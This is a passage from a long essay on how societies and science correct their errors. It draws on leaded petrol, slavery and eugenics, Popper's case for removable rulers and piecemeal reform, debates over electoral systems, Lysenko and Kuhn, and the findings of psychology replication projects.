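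Efforts to reduce smog first pushed lead out of American petrol. Carmakers fitted catalytic converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, and because lead destroys the converters, filling stations had to sell unleaded petrol from 1974. Average blood lead in the United States fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, in step with sales of leaded petrol, and this persuaded regulators to go further. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021. As with the Reform Act, much of the push came from a change that people had made for another reason.

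### Who could complain

Slaves and the inmates of institutions could not vote, and judges and editors seldom heard from them. Most people who breathed in lead could vote, or had parents who could, but no individual could notice the loss of a few IQ points or trace it to leaded petrol. This suggests that societies correct errors most slowly when the people harmed cannot make themselves heard, or when the harm is spread across many people and is small for each of them.

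Leaded petrol allows a rough test, because the same product did harm of both kinds. The refinery deaths were sudden and visible, and the companies soon changed how they made and handled the additive, but the public waited fifty years for protection. The ozone layer is a problem for this explanation, because CFCs harmed the whole world and people not yet born, yet governments signed a treaty 13 years after the first warning. Newborn babies can't speak for themselves either, but the maker of thalidomide, a sedative that caused terrible birth defects, withdrew it in West Germany in 1961, four years after its launch. Those babies had parents, and anyone could see the injuries. Whether victims can speak for themselves seems to matter less than whether somebody with influence will speak for them and how much the people in power stand to lose. That would also explain why Britain abolished slavery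 before the United States, although slaves had no vote in either country.

People who speak for others can misjudge what those others want. Brown observes that none of the abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted, and that nearly all of them expected freed slaves to carry on working much as before. Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that people are more likely to correct a systematic moral bias when everyone affected can take part. In Anderson's example, freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States disputed the terms of their work, and so changed what others understood by freedom. Parliament imposed unpaid work on freed people until 1838, which is the sort of arrangement that results when the people affected have no part in the decision.

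A defender of open societies can reply that Jamaica and Mississippi were never open to the people who suffered there, so their failures are evidence for openness. This reply has considerable merit. But if every long error shows that a society wasn't open enough, no evidence could count against the claim that open societies correct their errors. *Buck v. Bell* is also hard to explain this way, because informed people who were fully free to object mostly agreed with it.

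### How closed societies did

Closed societies sometimes acted faster, because an autocrat who was convinced could act without winning over a parliament. Tsar Alexander II freed about 23 million Russian serfs by decree in 1861, four years before American slavery ended, though the serfs then owed payments for their land for decades. The Soviet Union banned leaded petrol in Moscow and several other large cities by the late 1960s, when it was still widely used in American cities. China completed a national ban in 2000, within a few years of deciding on one.

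When a ruler corrects an error by decree, a later decree can reverse the correction. MacAskill's notes mention Wang Mang, who abolished slavery in China in AD 17 to weaken the landowning families. Rebels killed him six years later, and slavery continued. In the twentieth century, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union brought back forced labour for millions of people, long after their neighbours had given it up. The Soviet government also dropped eugenics around 1930, but on ideological grounds, and it was soon suppressing genetics too. The last countries to sell leaded petrol included North Korea, Myanmar and Algeria, all countries with little press freedom. Companies in democracies share the blame for the delay. In 2010 a British manufacturer admitted to bribing Indonesian officials to keep buying the additive.

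Sterilization is the closest comparison. Germany sterilized about 400,000 people in roughly eleven years. Sweden sterilized at least as large a share of its population, although it did so over forty years and many of those people wanted the operation. But Germany went on to murder at least 200,000 disabled patients. When a Catholic bishop denounced the killings from the pulpit in 1941, Hitler halted the gassing program. No one in Germany could check whether the killing had stopped, and doctors continued it more quietly with drugs and starvation until the Allies won the war.

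The defence that open societies eventually corrected these errors is therefore partly right. They did not reliably see the errors or act on them quickly, and two of the three corrections depended partly on events that had little to do with the argument, but they did let critics keep working. Brown told 80,000 Hours that an antislavery lobby worked in Britain for nearly fifty years, losing most of the time, and was still there when the politics shifted. Patterson likewise kept measuring lead until somebody needed the results. Help came slowly for the people waiting. Life expectancy at birth for a slave in Trinidad was about twenty years, and 46 years passed between the start of the London campaign and the Act.

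## Popper in 1945 on removable rulers and small reforms

The critics of slavery and leaded petrol had to outlast many governments that would not act. Karl Popper thought the remedy was to let people dismiss their rulers, rather than to find wiser ones. He also wanted reforms small enough that anyone could see whether they had worked.

Popper was a philosopher of science from Vienna who had watched democracy collapse in Austria and much of Europe. He wrote *The Open Society And Its Enemies* (1945) while teaching in New Zealand, and called it his war effort. *Open Society Unresolved* (Royer and Matei, 2023) traces the phrase "open society" to the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who used it in 1932 for a society united by love of all humankind. Popper required only that people question taboos and make up their own minds, and he thought the Western democracies already met this standard.

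### From science to politics

In Popper's account of science, no number of observations can prove a general theory, but a single observation can refute it. One black swan refutes the theory that all swans are white, however many white swans have been seen. Scientists therefore make progress by proposing theories and looking for errors in them. Popper later described this as a cycle of problem, tentative solution, elimination of error, and new problem. The replacement of CFCs followed this cycle, since some substitutes that spared the ozone layer warmed the climate. Popper would not have counted this as a failure, because he expected solutions to create new problems.

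In politics, a policy takes the place of the theory, and its effects on people take the place of the experiment. The comparison is weakest on motives. Ministers may lose office when a policy fails, so they have more reason to hide the failure than physicists, who lose little more than time and pride when a theory fails. Ministers also control much of the evidence, while physicists have rivals who are eager to point out their mistakes. Popper hoped that politicians would one day look for their own mistakes instead of explaining them away, but he relied on elections rather than on that hope.

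### Who should rule?

Plato asked who should rule, and answered that the wisest should. Popper thought the question itself was harmful. Every answer people give sounds sensible, but none tells them what to do if the ruler turns out to be a fool. The question also assumes that someone will hold unchecked power, but even tyrants depend on their secret police and hangmen. Each answer can also defeat itself, since the wisest man may conclude that the best man should rule, the best man may hand power to the majority, and the majority may choose a tyrant.

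Popper asked instead how to organise political institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He called a government a democracy if people can get rid of it without bloodshed, for example through a general election, and a tyranny if they can get rid of it only by a successful revolution, which usually means not at all. This is the source of Popper's criterion of judging a political system by how easily people can remove bad rulers and policies without violence.

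Popper granted that voters are often wrong and that a benevolent tyrant might have better policies than an elected government, but he still preferred a bad policy that people could work to change. One reason was that a dictator discourages criticism and so hears few complaints, so even a kind one has no good way to find out whether the policies are working. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, an article for *The Economist*, Popper (1988) added that even a benevolent dictator takes away everybody else's responsibility. This objection is close to Mill's point about automatons, and it would hold even if the dictator never made a mistake.

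Popper's *On the Theory of Democracy* (Der Spiegel, 1987) goes further, holding that it does not matter who rules as long as people can remove the government without bloodshed, because a government that can lose office has a strong incentive to keep people content. That overstates the case. A government can do a great deal in the four or five years before the next election, including things no later government can undo, such as starting a war. It can also keep voters content by shifting burdens onto people who have no vote.

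### When voters choose a tyrant

If the people have a right to rule, they presumably have a right to hand power to a dictator. Popper called this the paradox of democracy and thought it left believers in majority rule with no consistent reply. Democrats of Popper's kind can reply consistently because they never claimed that the majority is right. They have decided to resist tyranny, and they treat voting as the best means so far of doing so. In 1988 Popper wrote that no majority, however large, should be entitled to give up the rule of law that lets people dismiss a government.

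That resolves the logical problem but does not protect anybody. In March 1933 the Reichstag voted to let Hitler's government make laws on its own. The vote was well over the two-thirds that the constitution required, with the Communist deputies in prison or in hiding. A Project Syndicate commentary points out that Popper's definition is no help when the people leaving office believe in democracy and their replacements do not. A country can meet his criterion until the day a government refuses to leave, and Popper conceded that no foolproof method of avoiding tyranny exists.

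This is the background to his best-known passage, an endnote reprinted online as *Karl Popper on the Paradoxes of Tolerance and Democracy*. Popper argued that a society that tolerates everyone, including people bent on destroying tolerance, will end up with no tolerance. This part is popular with people who want to ban hateful opinions, but he went on to say that suppression would be most unwise as long as argument and public opinion can keep intolerant movements in check. He wanted to reserve the right to use force against movements that forbid their followers to listen to argument and teach them to answer it with fists or pistols.

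Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, concludes that Popper did not advocate censorship. This is right about most opinions but slightly understates what Popper would ban, because the same note places any movement preaching intolerance outside the law and treats incitement to persecution as a crime like incitement to murder. A government that decides who counts as intolerant can apply the label to its opponents to avoid losing to them. Popper's limit is safest when it concerns conduct that a court can check, such as violence against opponents, and when people remain free to criticize the ban, as Mill's argument requires.

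### How discerning voters have to be

Popper's theory does not require voters to be wise or even well informed. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how far this is true. Suppose a country votes at the end of every term, and each new government, including any replacement, is bad with probability r. Voters remove a bad government with probability b and, by mistake, a good one with probability g.

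Let P be the long-run share of time under bad government. The country goes from bad to good at the rate P × b × (1 − r), and from good to bad at the rate (1 − P) × g × r. In the long run the two rates must be equal, which gives

P = gr / (gr + b(1 − r)).

| Chance a new government is bad (r) | Chance voters remove a bad one (b) | Chance voters remove a good one (g) | Share of time under bad government (P) |
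|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 57% |

Voters affect the result only through the ratio of b to g, so removing all governments twice as often would not change it. In the third row, voters are three times as likely to remove a bad government as a good one, which lowers the share to a quarter. They would have to be nine times as likely to lower it to a tenth.

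A country whose voters cannot tell good governments from bad ones is governed no better on average than one that picks a dictator by lottery. But it does avoid the worst outcome. In the first row, only about 3 percent of bad governments would last more than five terms, whereas a bad dictator may stay for life. So even undiscerning voters can protect a country from a permanent bad ruler, which is roughly what Popper claimed. Elections also make government better on average only if voters have some discernment, and whether real voters do is an empirical question.

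The last row is awkward for Popper, who suspected that rulers have rarely been above average, morally or intellectually. If four new governments in five are bad, even fairly discerning voters spend more than half their time under bad ones, so the quality of the available rulers matters a good deal. He partly admitted this in 1987, when he wrote that without a strong opposition, voters will keep a bad government for lack of anything better. The model also omits the incentive to behave well before an election, and it assumes that losers leave and that the harm stops when they go.

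### Two parties or many

Popper thought election day should be a day of judgment on the government. He argued that proportional representation, which gives each party seats in line with its share of the vote, undermines this. It tends to produce several parties and therefore coalitions, whose members can blame each other. A party that loses a tenth of the vote treats this as a dip in popularity, and may stay in office by finding a small coalition partner. Under this system, members of parliament owe their seats to the party, so they have little freedom to vote against it. In a two-party system, a defeated party has to ask what it got wrong, and after two or three defeats it may search frantically for new ideas, which he considered healthy.

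Deutsch makes a similar case with a German example. Between 1949 and 1998 the Free Democrats were the country's third-largest party and never won more than 12.8 percent of the vote. They twice switched partners, and three times they put the less popular of the two large parties into power. A Free Democrat was foreign minister for all but two weeks of the last 29 of those years. Deutsch also thinks a compromise between two explanations is usually worse than either. If so, a coalition's policy may not properly test anybody's idea. On the podcast Conversations with Tyler in 2021, he defended first past the post, Britain's system, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins. He called it the most error-correcting electoral system possible, but said it was only a tiny part of the institutions that matter.

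The host, economist Tyler Cowen, replied that coalition partners monitor each other and know more than voters do. Deutsch answered that coalition politicians spend their energy working out what to offer each other, and that nobody can run controlled experiments on electoral systems. The lack of such experiments should lower Deutsch's confidence as much as Cowen's.

A Canadian blog post, *What’s wrong with Popper’s case against PR?* (2018), applies Popper's test to first past the post, the system he preferred. Popper assumed that people who do not vote for a party are voting against it. By that standard, most Canadian governments hold office against the wishes of the majority, because a party can win most of the seats with far less than half the vote. A coalition of a 40 percent party and a 20 percent party at least has members backed by 60 percent of voters, though the post concedes that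 those voters may not all like the mixture. The results were worse in New Zealand, where Popper wrote his book. In 1978 and 1981, the governing National Party won fewer votes than Labour but more seats, and stayed in power. New Zealanders voted for a proportional system in 1993.

Some of Popper's other complaints apply less widely than he thought. He objected that proportional systems make people vote for a party and not a person, but voters in Ireland's proportional system rank individual candidates. He praised the American two-party system, yet the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one party seldom controls both the presidency and Congress, so Americans often can't tell whom to blame either. He also disliked how hard coalitions are to keep together. *Proportional Representation cures cancer & wipes out poverty…*, a blog post mostly sceptical of proportional systems, cites the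 political scientist Arend Lijphart's argument that a long-lived cabinet does not necessarily make better policy.

Much of this dispute is about what elections are for. Hinz (2022), in *Proportional representation*, quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett's test that a voting procedure is fair if it reflects voters' preferences as accurately as possible. Winer's *In defense of majoritarianism* argues that terms like "wasted" votes are clear only to someone who starts from such a principle, and that majoritarians regard disproportionality as a virtue. Someone who accepts Popper's purpose still needs to show that first past the post serves it. First past the post turns small swings into changes of government, which makes good and bad governments alike more likely to fall, and in the model this brings no benefit. The system helps only if clear responsibility helps voters tell good governments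 from bad ones. That is plausible, but Popper offered little beyond reasoning for it. His criterion gives a much stronger reason to reject dictatorship than to prefer either the British or the Dutch electoral system over the other.

### One institution at a time

Popper also argued that between elections, governments should make piecemeal reforms instead of rebuilding society from a blueprint of the ideal. A piecemeal reformer looks for the worst existing evils and changes one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance or the courts. People can agree that hunger is bad more easily than they can agree on an ideal. If only one institution changes, observers have some chance of seeing what the change did, and the government can reverse a mistake without too much harm. Rebuilding a whole society hurts many people, so the planner has to override complaints, and in silencing the unreasonable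 ones will silence the reasonable ones too. It also takes longer than one leader's life, and the next leader may not want the same society. Popper said engineers can design whole factories at once only because they have already made their mistakes on a long series of models and small improvements.

His Russian example was Lenin, who brought back money, markets and some private trade after an attempt to do without them had wrecked the economy. Popper called this a kind of piecemeal engineering. By the time he wrote, the Soviet government had also forced peasants into collective farms, which led to some 10 million deaths according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Popper was slower to see this failure, because the Soviet Union, as a closed society, had hidden its full extent from the world and because he was reluctant to criticise an ally against Hitler.

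In "The Use of Knowledge in Society", published the same year, the economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason for distrusting comprehensive plans. Much of the knowledge that an economy depends on consists of temporary local facts, such as which machine is idle or which ship will sail half empty. Nobody has all of these facts, and a central office that gathers them into statistics loses the details that matter. Prices let people adjust to such facts without needing to know them. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises and thousands of users economise on it.

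Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, describes how Soviet planners, who worked without such prices, judged success by the amount of raw material used. Factories therefore made heavier and heavier chandeliers, until Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1957 that they might fall from the ceiling. If the plan called for 1,000 coffins and only 800 people died, workers made the other 200 anyway. A faster computer would have helped with the plan's arithmetic, but not with facts that nobody had reported. Prices also leave out some harms. The price of leaded petrol did not include the harm to children who breathed the fumes, so someone had to measure that harm and a government had to act on it.

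In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials already work by small steps and are mostly right to. They compare a few options that differ slightly from present policy, try one, and return to the matter later. Textbooks told them to rank their goals, list every option and choose the best, but nobody has the time or knowledge to do that for a problem like inflation. Officials can also agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. American liberals backed wider old-age insurance to strengthen the welfare state, while conservatives backed it to reduce union demands for private pensions. If a step neglected a group's interests, Lindblom expected the group's own watchdog to complain. But Carrie Buck had no effective watchdog, even in court, and a series of small steps can leave out the same people each time.

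### Reforms that only work together

Alexander objects that Popper allows only two choices, fixing one problem at a time or rebuilding everything, when a government could tackle several connected problems together. Suppose a country scores 10 with its present tax and welfare systems. Changing taxes alone would take it to 8 and changing welfare alone to 7, but changing both would take it to 15. A reformer who tries either change on its own will see things get worse, reverse it and decide that the present system is best. Alexander calls such a position a local optimum, meaning that every small change makes things worse even though a larger change would improve them. Alexander's examples of successful packages are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War.

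Popper's concern about knowledge still applies, because the reformer doesn't know which package of policies would be better than the current one. With ten connected policies, each of which can stay or change, there are 1,024 possible packages. A country that tried a new one every five years would need about 5,000 years to try them all. Theory and the experience of other countries can shorten the list a great deal, but somebody still has to choose before the results are known. A government can also excuse almost any failure by saying that the rest of the package is not yet in place.

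Attlee's case suggests that the size of a reform matters less than whether people can undo it. He lost office in 1951, when Labour won more votes than the Conservatives but fewer seats. The Conservatives then began returning the steel industry to private owners but kept the National Health Service, so Britain could still judge the reforms separately even though they had come as a package. Piecemeal reform also doesn't have to be gradual. Parliament's gradual approach to slavery in the 1820s achieved little, and nobody needed another experiment to learn what slavery did to people. Popper told reformers to attack the most urgent evils first, and abolishing slavery outright would have followed that advice.

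### What an election leaves in place

Voters changed the party in the White House three times between 1925 and 1965, but the policy of relying on the lead industry for most of the research on whether its product was safe stayed in place. Popper knew about part of this problem. He admitted that civil servants are difficult, if not impossible, to hold accountable, and he wanted the state to protect the economically weak from the economically strong. But he never worked out how voters could dismiss a permanent official or an industry lobby. Lindblom took the problem more seriously in *Politics and Markets* (1977) than he had in 1959. He argued that business has a privileged position in democracies because governments depend on firms to invest and often give way to them without being asked.

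In *The Cost of Bad Rulers*, Samuel Kuypers (2026) proposes a wider test. A good system minimises the cost of replacing bad decision-makers of every kind, including violence, delay and the effort of finding out who is at fault. Kuypers argues that competitive private firms do better on this test than nationalised ones, because customers and staff can leave and a board that knows the business can dismiss the chief executive. To judge a nationalised firm, voters would have to study the industry in detail for almost no personal gain. Swiss cantons, which set many of their own taxes, compete for residents and companies in a similar way to private firms.

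The wider test works well where the people who suffer are the ones who can leave. Drivers could switch between brands of petrol, but the people breathing the fumes had no such choice. As the election model shows, easy replacement can also remove good decision-makers as fast as bad ones. Many countries deliberately make judges hard to remove, so that they can rule against the people who would like to replace them. Popper wanted checks and balances of this sort as well as elections, so he could not have wanted every official to be easy to dismiss.

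Kuypers also considers the family, where children cannot easily replace their parents, and therefore concludes that parents should use their authority sparingly and involve children in decisions. This is sound advice for parents, who mostly love their children, but applying it to any other ruler whom nobody can dismiss, including an AI system, means relying on the ruler's good intentions, which Popper devised his criterion to avoid.

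## How well science has corrected itself since the 1940s

Popper based his model of politics on science, which has no elections to remove a bad theory. A theory loses support only if other scientists check it, publish what they find and persuade their colleagues. Researchers have now measured how often scientists check each other's results and whether anyone takes notice when a result fails.

### Merton's norms and Lysenko's wheat

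In a 1942 essay, the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought held science together. Scientists judge a claim by the same standards whatever the nationality, race or class of the person making it. They treat findings as common property and publish them. They are disinterested, by which Merton meant that the profession keeps self-interest in check, not that scientists are unusually honest. He thought fraud was rare because scientists know that rivals will examine their work. They also practise organised scepticism, even on subjects that a church or a government would prefer them to leave alone. Merton had Nazi Germany in mind, where the government had dismissed Jewish scientists and some physicists denounced relativity as Jewish.

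A clearer case soon followed in the Soviet Union, where the agronomist Trofim Lysenko claimed that chilling moistened seed would raise grain yields, and later that plants pass on such acquired changes to their offspring. He dismissed genetics as bourgeois. Geneticists argued with him openly in the 1930s, but the secret police arrested the most eminent of them, Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Several opponents recanted before the meeting closed. Universities dismissed others and stopped teaching genetics. Lysenko kept much of his power until 1964, when his protector, Nikita Khrushchev, lost office. By then biologists elsewhere had found the structure of DNA and deciphered much of the genetic code.

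Harvests should have exposed Lysenko's false theory of wheat sooner, but he collected much of his evidence through questionnaires to collective farms, whose managers had good reason to report success. Soviet physics fared better. In 1949 officials planned a similar meeting to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics but cancelled it, by one account after physicists warned that the atomic bomb depended on both theories. The Lysenko affair is strong evidence that a government can stop scientists from correcting an error, but a closed society can still do good science when its rulers badly need the right answer. The affair doesn't show how well scientists correct themselves when nobody is threatening them.

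### Kuhn's challenge

Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist who became a historian, claimed in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists in free societies resist correction too. They normally work, he argued, within a paradigm, a shared framework of theories, methods and model solutions. When a result contradicts the framework, they usually blame the instrument or the experimenter, or put the puzzle aside. They abandon the framework only when such puzzles have piled up and a rival framework is available. Even then, argument may not settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about which problems are important and what counts as solving them.

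Scientists sometimes have good reason to keep a theory that observations seem to contradict. In the nineteenth century, Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they supposed there was another planet, named it Vulcan and looked for it for decades. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Astronomers had reasoned the same way both times, and they could not have known from the method beforehand that it would work for Uranus and fail for Mercury.

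Popper answered Kuhn at a London conference in 1965. He agreed that many scientists never question their framework, but he thought they had been badly taught and that the habit was dangerous. He also conceded that some dogmatism is useful, since people who drop a theory at the first criticism never find out how strong it is. But he argued that people can break out of a framework whenever they try, though only into another and, with luck, roomier one. In *The Open Society* he had already said that science does not need unbiased scientists, because rivals who criticise each other in public will catch one another's mistakes.

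That is a good answer to the claim that scientists cannot escape their frameworks, but it leaves open how long they take. The physicist Max Planck suspected that it takes a generation, because a new truth is accepted when its opponents die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and compared the 3,076 narrow subfields where they had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had lived.

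Azoulay and colleagues found that after a star scientist died, former collaborators published about 21 percent fewer papers in the star's subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more. Nearly all of the increase was in influential work. The number of outsiders' papers that ended up among the most cited 1 percent rose by almost 38 percent, while the number of their least cited papers did not increase. Many of the newcomers came from other fields, and the growth came from papers that cited nothing from within the subfield. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the stars while they were alive, and there was little sign that the stars had used grants or journals to keep them out. But fewer newcomers entered after a star's death where the star's close collaborators held positions that let them limit access to funding or publication.

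This is solid evidence that eminence discourages competition, but it doesn't quite confirm Planck's claim. Nobody showed that the stars were wrong, and a field can change direction without correcting an error. Several earlier studies tested whether established scientists are slower than novices to accept a revolutionary theory, and found little support for the idea. The 8.6 percent change is also modest, which suggests that most of the outsiders who wanted to enter these subfields had not been waiting for a star to die.

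### Why correction is not automatic

Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, made the simpler criticism that scientists hardly ever repeat a study with new data to see whether the result holds. A search of the 100 most cited psychology journals since 1900 had found that only about 1 percent of papers were such replications. Fewer than a fifth of the replications repeated the original method directly, and about half involved the original researchers.

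How much this matters depends on how many published findings are false. Ioannidis used an estimate for psychology that is easy to reconstruct. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. Their studies are small, so they detect a real effect only 35 percent of the time, which gives 35 correct discoveries. By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5 percent of the time. So about 45 of the 900 false ideas will pass as well. Of the 80 discoveries that researchers then publish, 45 are false, or 56 percent. If about 4 percent of discoveries ever get a replication, which Ioannidis considered generous, the published record looks roughly like this:

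| | Replication reaches the right answer | Replication reaches the wrong answer | Nobody replicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery is true | At most 1% | Well under 1% | 43% |
| Discovery is false | At most 1% | 2% | 53% |

On these figures, a replication exposes a false discovery in at most one case in a hundred. The 53 percent is uncertain, however, because it depends on how many of the ideas were true at the start. If half were true instead of a tenth, only one discovery in eight would be false. Ioannidis gave a range of 30 to 95 percent for false findings that nobody has challenged. The near-absence of replications is much better established. Researchers had little reason to attempt them, because editors and reviewers undervalued them and anyone who refuted a colleague could expect trouble and little credit. Researchers were readier to publish refutations in genetics, where the work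 could be quick and cheap and the original claim famous.

### What the replications found

The Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals and reported the results in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). They used the original materials where they could, asked the original researchers to review their plans, and published those plans before collecting data. Of the original studies, 97 percent had found a significant effect, compared with 36 percent of the replications. If every original effect had been real and accurately measured, about 89 replications should have found one. The replications' effects were half as large as the originals on average. About half of the findings in cognitive psychology held up, compared with a quarter in social psychology. Surprising findings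 replicated less often than unsurprising ones.

The largest check so far is SCORE, a project that was funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and reported in April 2026. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The papers covered economics, education, political science, sociology and business as well as psychology. The replications found a significant effect in the same direction, the usual test of success, for 55.1 percent of the claims. Some papers supplied several claims, and the figure is 49.3 percent if each paper counts only once. In nearly 10 percent of papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

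The effects shrank too, from a median of 0.25 to 0.10 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The square of this number is the share of the variation that an effect accounts for, so that share fell from about 6 percent to 1 percent. Some shrinkage was inevitable, because the team replicated only positive results, and a study is more likely to be positive when luck has inflated its effect. But journals cause the same problem on a far larger scale by preferring to publish positive results. In a sample of 200 papers, about 90 percent of the reported outcomes were significant.

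The replication rate also depends heavily on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 measures and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. Suppose an original study found an effect of 0.40, and a larger replication finds 0.20, with a confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.28. The replication passes the usual test, because the effect is statistically significant and in the same direction, but it fails a stricter one, because 0.40 lies outside the interval. Pooling the two studies makes the evidence for an effect look even stronger, but the pool includes the original result, whose reliability is in question. The usual test might be enough for somebody deciding whether a teaching method does any good, but somebody deciding whether it is worth the money needs the stricter one.

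Even by the most generous measure, a quarter of the papers failed to replicate. But a single failure doesn't prove that the original claim was wrong. The replication may have been unlucky, or may have differed from the original in a way that nobody thought important. The sample also wasn't fully random, because the team could only repeat studies that were affordable and that interested somebody.

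### Sharing the data

Before collecting new data, a critic can check whether the original data support the published numbers. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises SCORE's attempts to do this. Only 24 percent of 600 papers had data available. Analysts reran the original analysis for 143 papers and got approximately the same numbers 74 percent of the time. This rose to 91 percent when the authors had shared both data and code, and fell to 38 percent when analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census.

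In another part of the project, at least five analysts reanalyzed the data from each of 100 papers, each choosing their own way to answer the same question. About three-quarters of these analyses led to the original conclusion, and 2 percent to the opposite one. Most of the rest were inconclusive. A reader of a single paper sees only one analysis and can't tell how much the conclusion depended on the choice of method.

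In response, more journals now require authors to share their data. The share of journals in the sample with this rule rose from 27 percent in 2018 to 52 percent by 2025, according to WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a summary of the data-sharing study. This is an institutional correction, because it makes later errors easier to find. But authors who choose to share may simply be more careful, so the rules might raise the success rate less than the 91 percent suggests. Reproducing a result from the same data also shows only that the arithmetic was accurate. Economics was among the best fields for sharing data and reproducing results, yet it had the lowest replication rate of the six disciplines, 42.5 percent. With only 24 economics papers, that ranking could be chance, but it is a reason not to treat open data as a cure.

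### What happens after a failure

A failed replication corrects nothing if researchers keep using the original result. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, followed 80 papers from three replication projects covering psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. The papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not close after the failures became public. Of the later citations that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy examined, only 12 percent mentioned the failure.

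They suspect that reviewers apply lower standards when a result is interesting. That fits the finding that experts can often tell in advance which results will fail to replicate. In SCORE, the best forecasts by groups of people were right 76 to 78 percent of the time. Colleagues evidently doubted many of these papers but had little reason to act on their doubts.

Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with a larger sample of failures. They compared citations to 228 papers after failed replications with the same papers' earlier citation trends. Citations fell by about 14 percent after the failures, from 24 a year to 21, and the drop grew with time. Because each paper served as its own comparison, this is probably the better estimate of how researchers respond, although general doubts about psychology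 in those years could explain part of the drop. Even so, a decline of this size is a weak response to evidence that a finding may not be real.

*Psychology, replication & beyond* describes psychology as something like trench warfare, in which believers cite the successful replications, sceptics cite the failures, and a theory fades mainly because people lose interest. This would not have surprised Kuhn. But small changes to procedure may help. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) reports three experiments in which belief in a refuted result fell sharply when the refutation appeared in the same journal as the original, which any editor could arrange, and also when the original authors conceded.

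### Whether the failures count for or against science

The Open Science Collaboration argued that its project shows science behaving as it should, and there is much truth in this. Psychologists tested their own field and published embarrassing results in one of the world's leading journals without anyone going to prison. A Soviet geneticist in 1950 could not have organised a similar project.

But finding no errors would also have counted as success, so it is fairer to ask how long correction took and whether errors became rarer. A critic pointed out in 1959 that nearly all published results in psychology were positive, and Ioannidis noted that this had not changed by 2012. As with leaded petrol, the testing came half a century after the early warning. Among papers published from 2009 to 2018, Tyner and colleagues found no significant change in replication rates by year of publication. Most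 of the new data-sharing rules are too recent to have affected those papers, so the main test of the reforms is still to come.

Some also argue that a high failure rate is healthy. Science needs risky ideas, most of which turn out to be wrong, and replicating papers that no one reads would be wasteful. Nearly 40 percent of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations in their first three years. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* simulates researchers who publish first and then replicate whatever attracts interest. This approach is sensible, and if interesting papers fail more often, they are the right ones to check. But it works only if somebody does the replications. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found 89 highly cited medical studies that met its criteria, and only 24 of them had a suitable replication.

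The replication projects are therefore good evidence that free scientists can find their errors, but not that they routinely do. Noticing seems to be the easiest of the five steps of correction here, since experts are good at predicting which results will fail to replicate. Testing is rare because it brings little reward. No single person or body makes the decision to change, because each researcher decides separately whether to stop citing a result.

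### Where a mistake breaks something

Science corrects some errors much faster than others. In September 2011, physicists on an experiment called OPERA reported that neutrinos, nearly massless particles, had travelled from Switzerland to Italy slightly faster than light. By the following February they had found a loose fibre-optic cable in their timing system, and other groups soon measured the speed and found that it did not exceed that of light. The claim contradicted a theory that physicists use every day, and it was precise enough for rivals to test. A finding can last for years if it contradicts nothing that anyone relies on, as with the finding that people walk more slowly after reading words about old age.

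Money can have a similar effect. Drug companies use university biologists' findings to look for treatments, and a false finding can waste years of work. Two companies therefore repeated landmark experiments in their own laboratories. According to the Open Science Collaboration, the results held up in only 11 percent of cases at one company and 25 percent at the other. The companies gave too few details for others to judge why so many results failed, so these figures are less reliable than SCORE's. But they suggest that findings in cell biology were no more reliable than those in psychology before somebody tried to build on them. In cell biology, though, the companies discovered the problem because they would have borne the loss.

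Harm alone does not ensure that an error is corrected. Mistakes in medicine kill people, yet most highly cited clinical studies had no suitable replication. If a drug raises the risk of death from 10 to 11 percent, a doctor with 200 patients on it will see about 22 deaths instead of 20, and cannot tell that the drug caused the extra two. Only a large trial can show it, because the harm is spread thinly, as it was with leaded petrol. On Lysenko's farms, by contrast, the managers could see how the crops were doing but could not safely report it.

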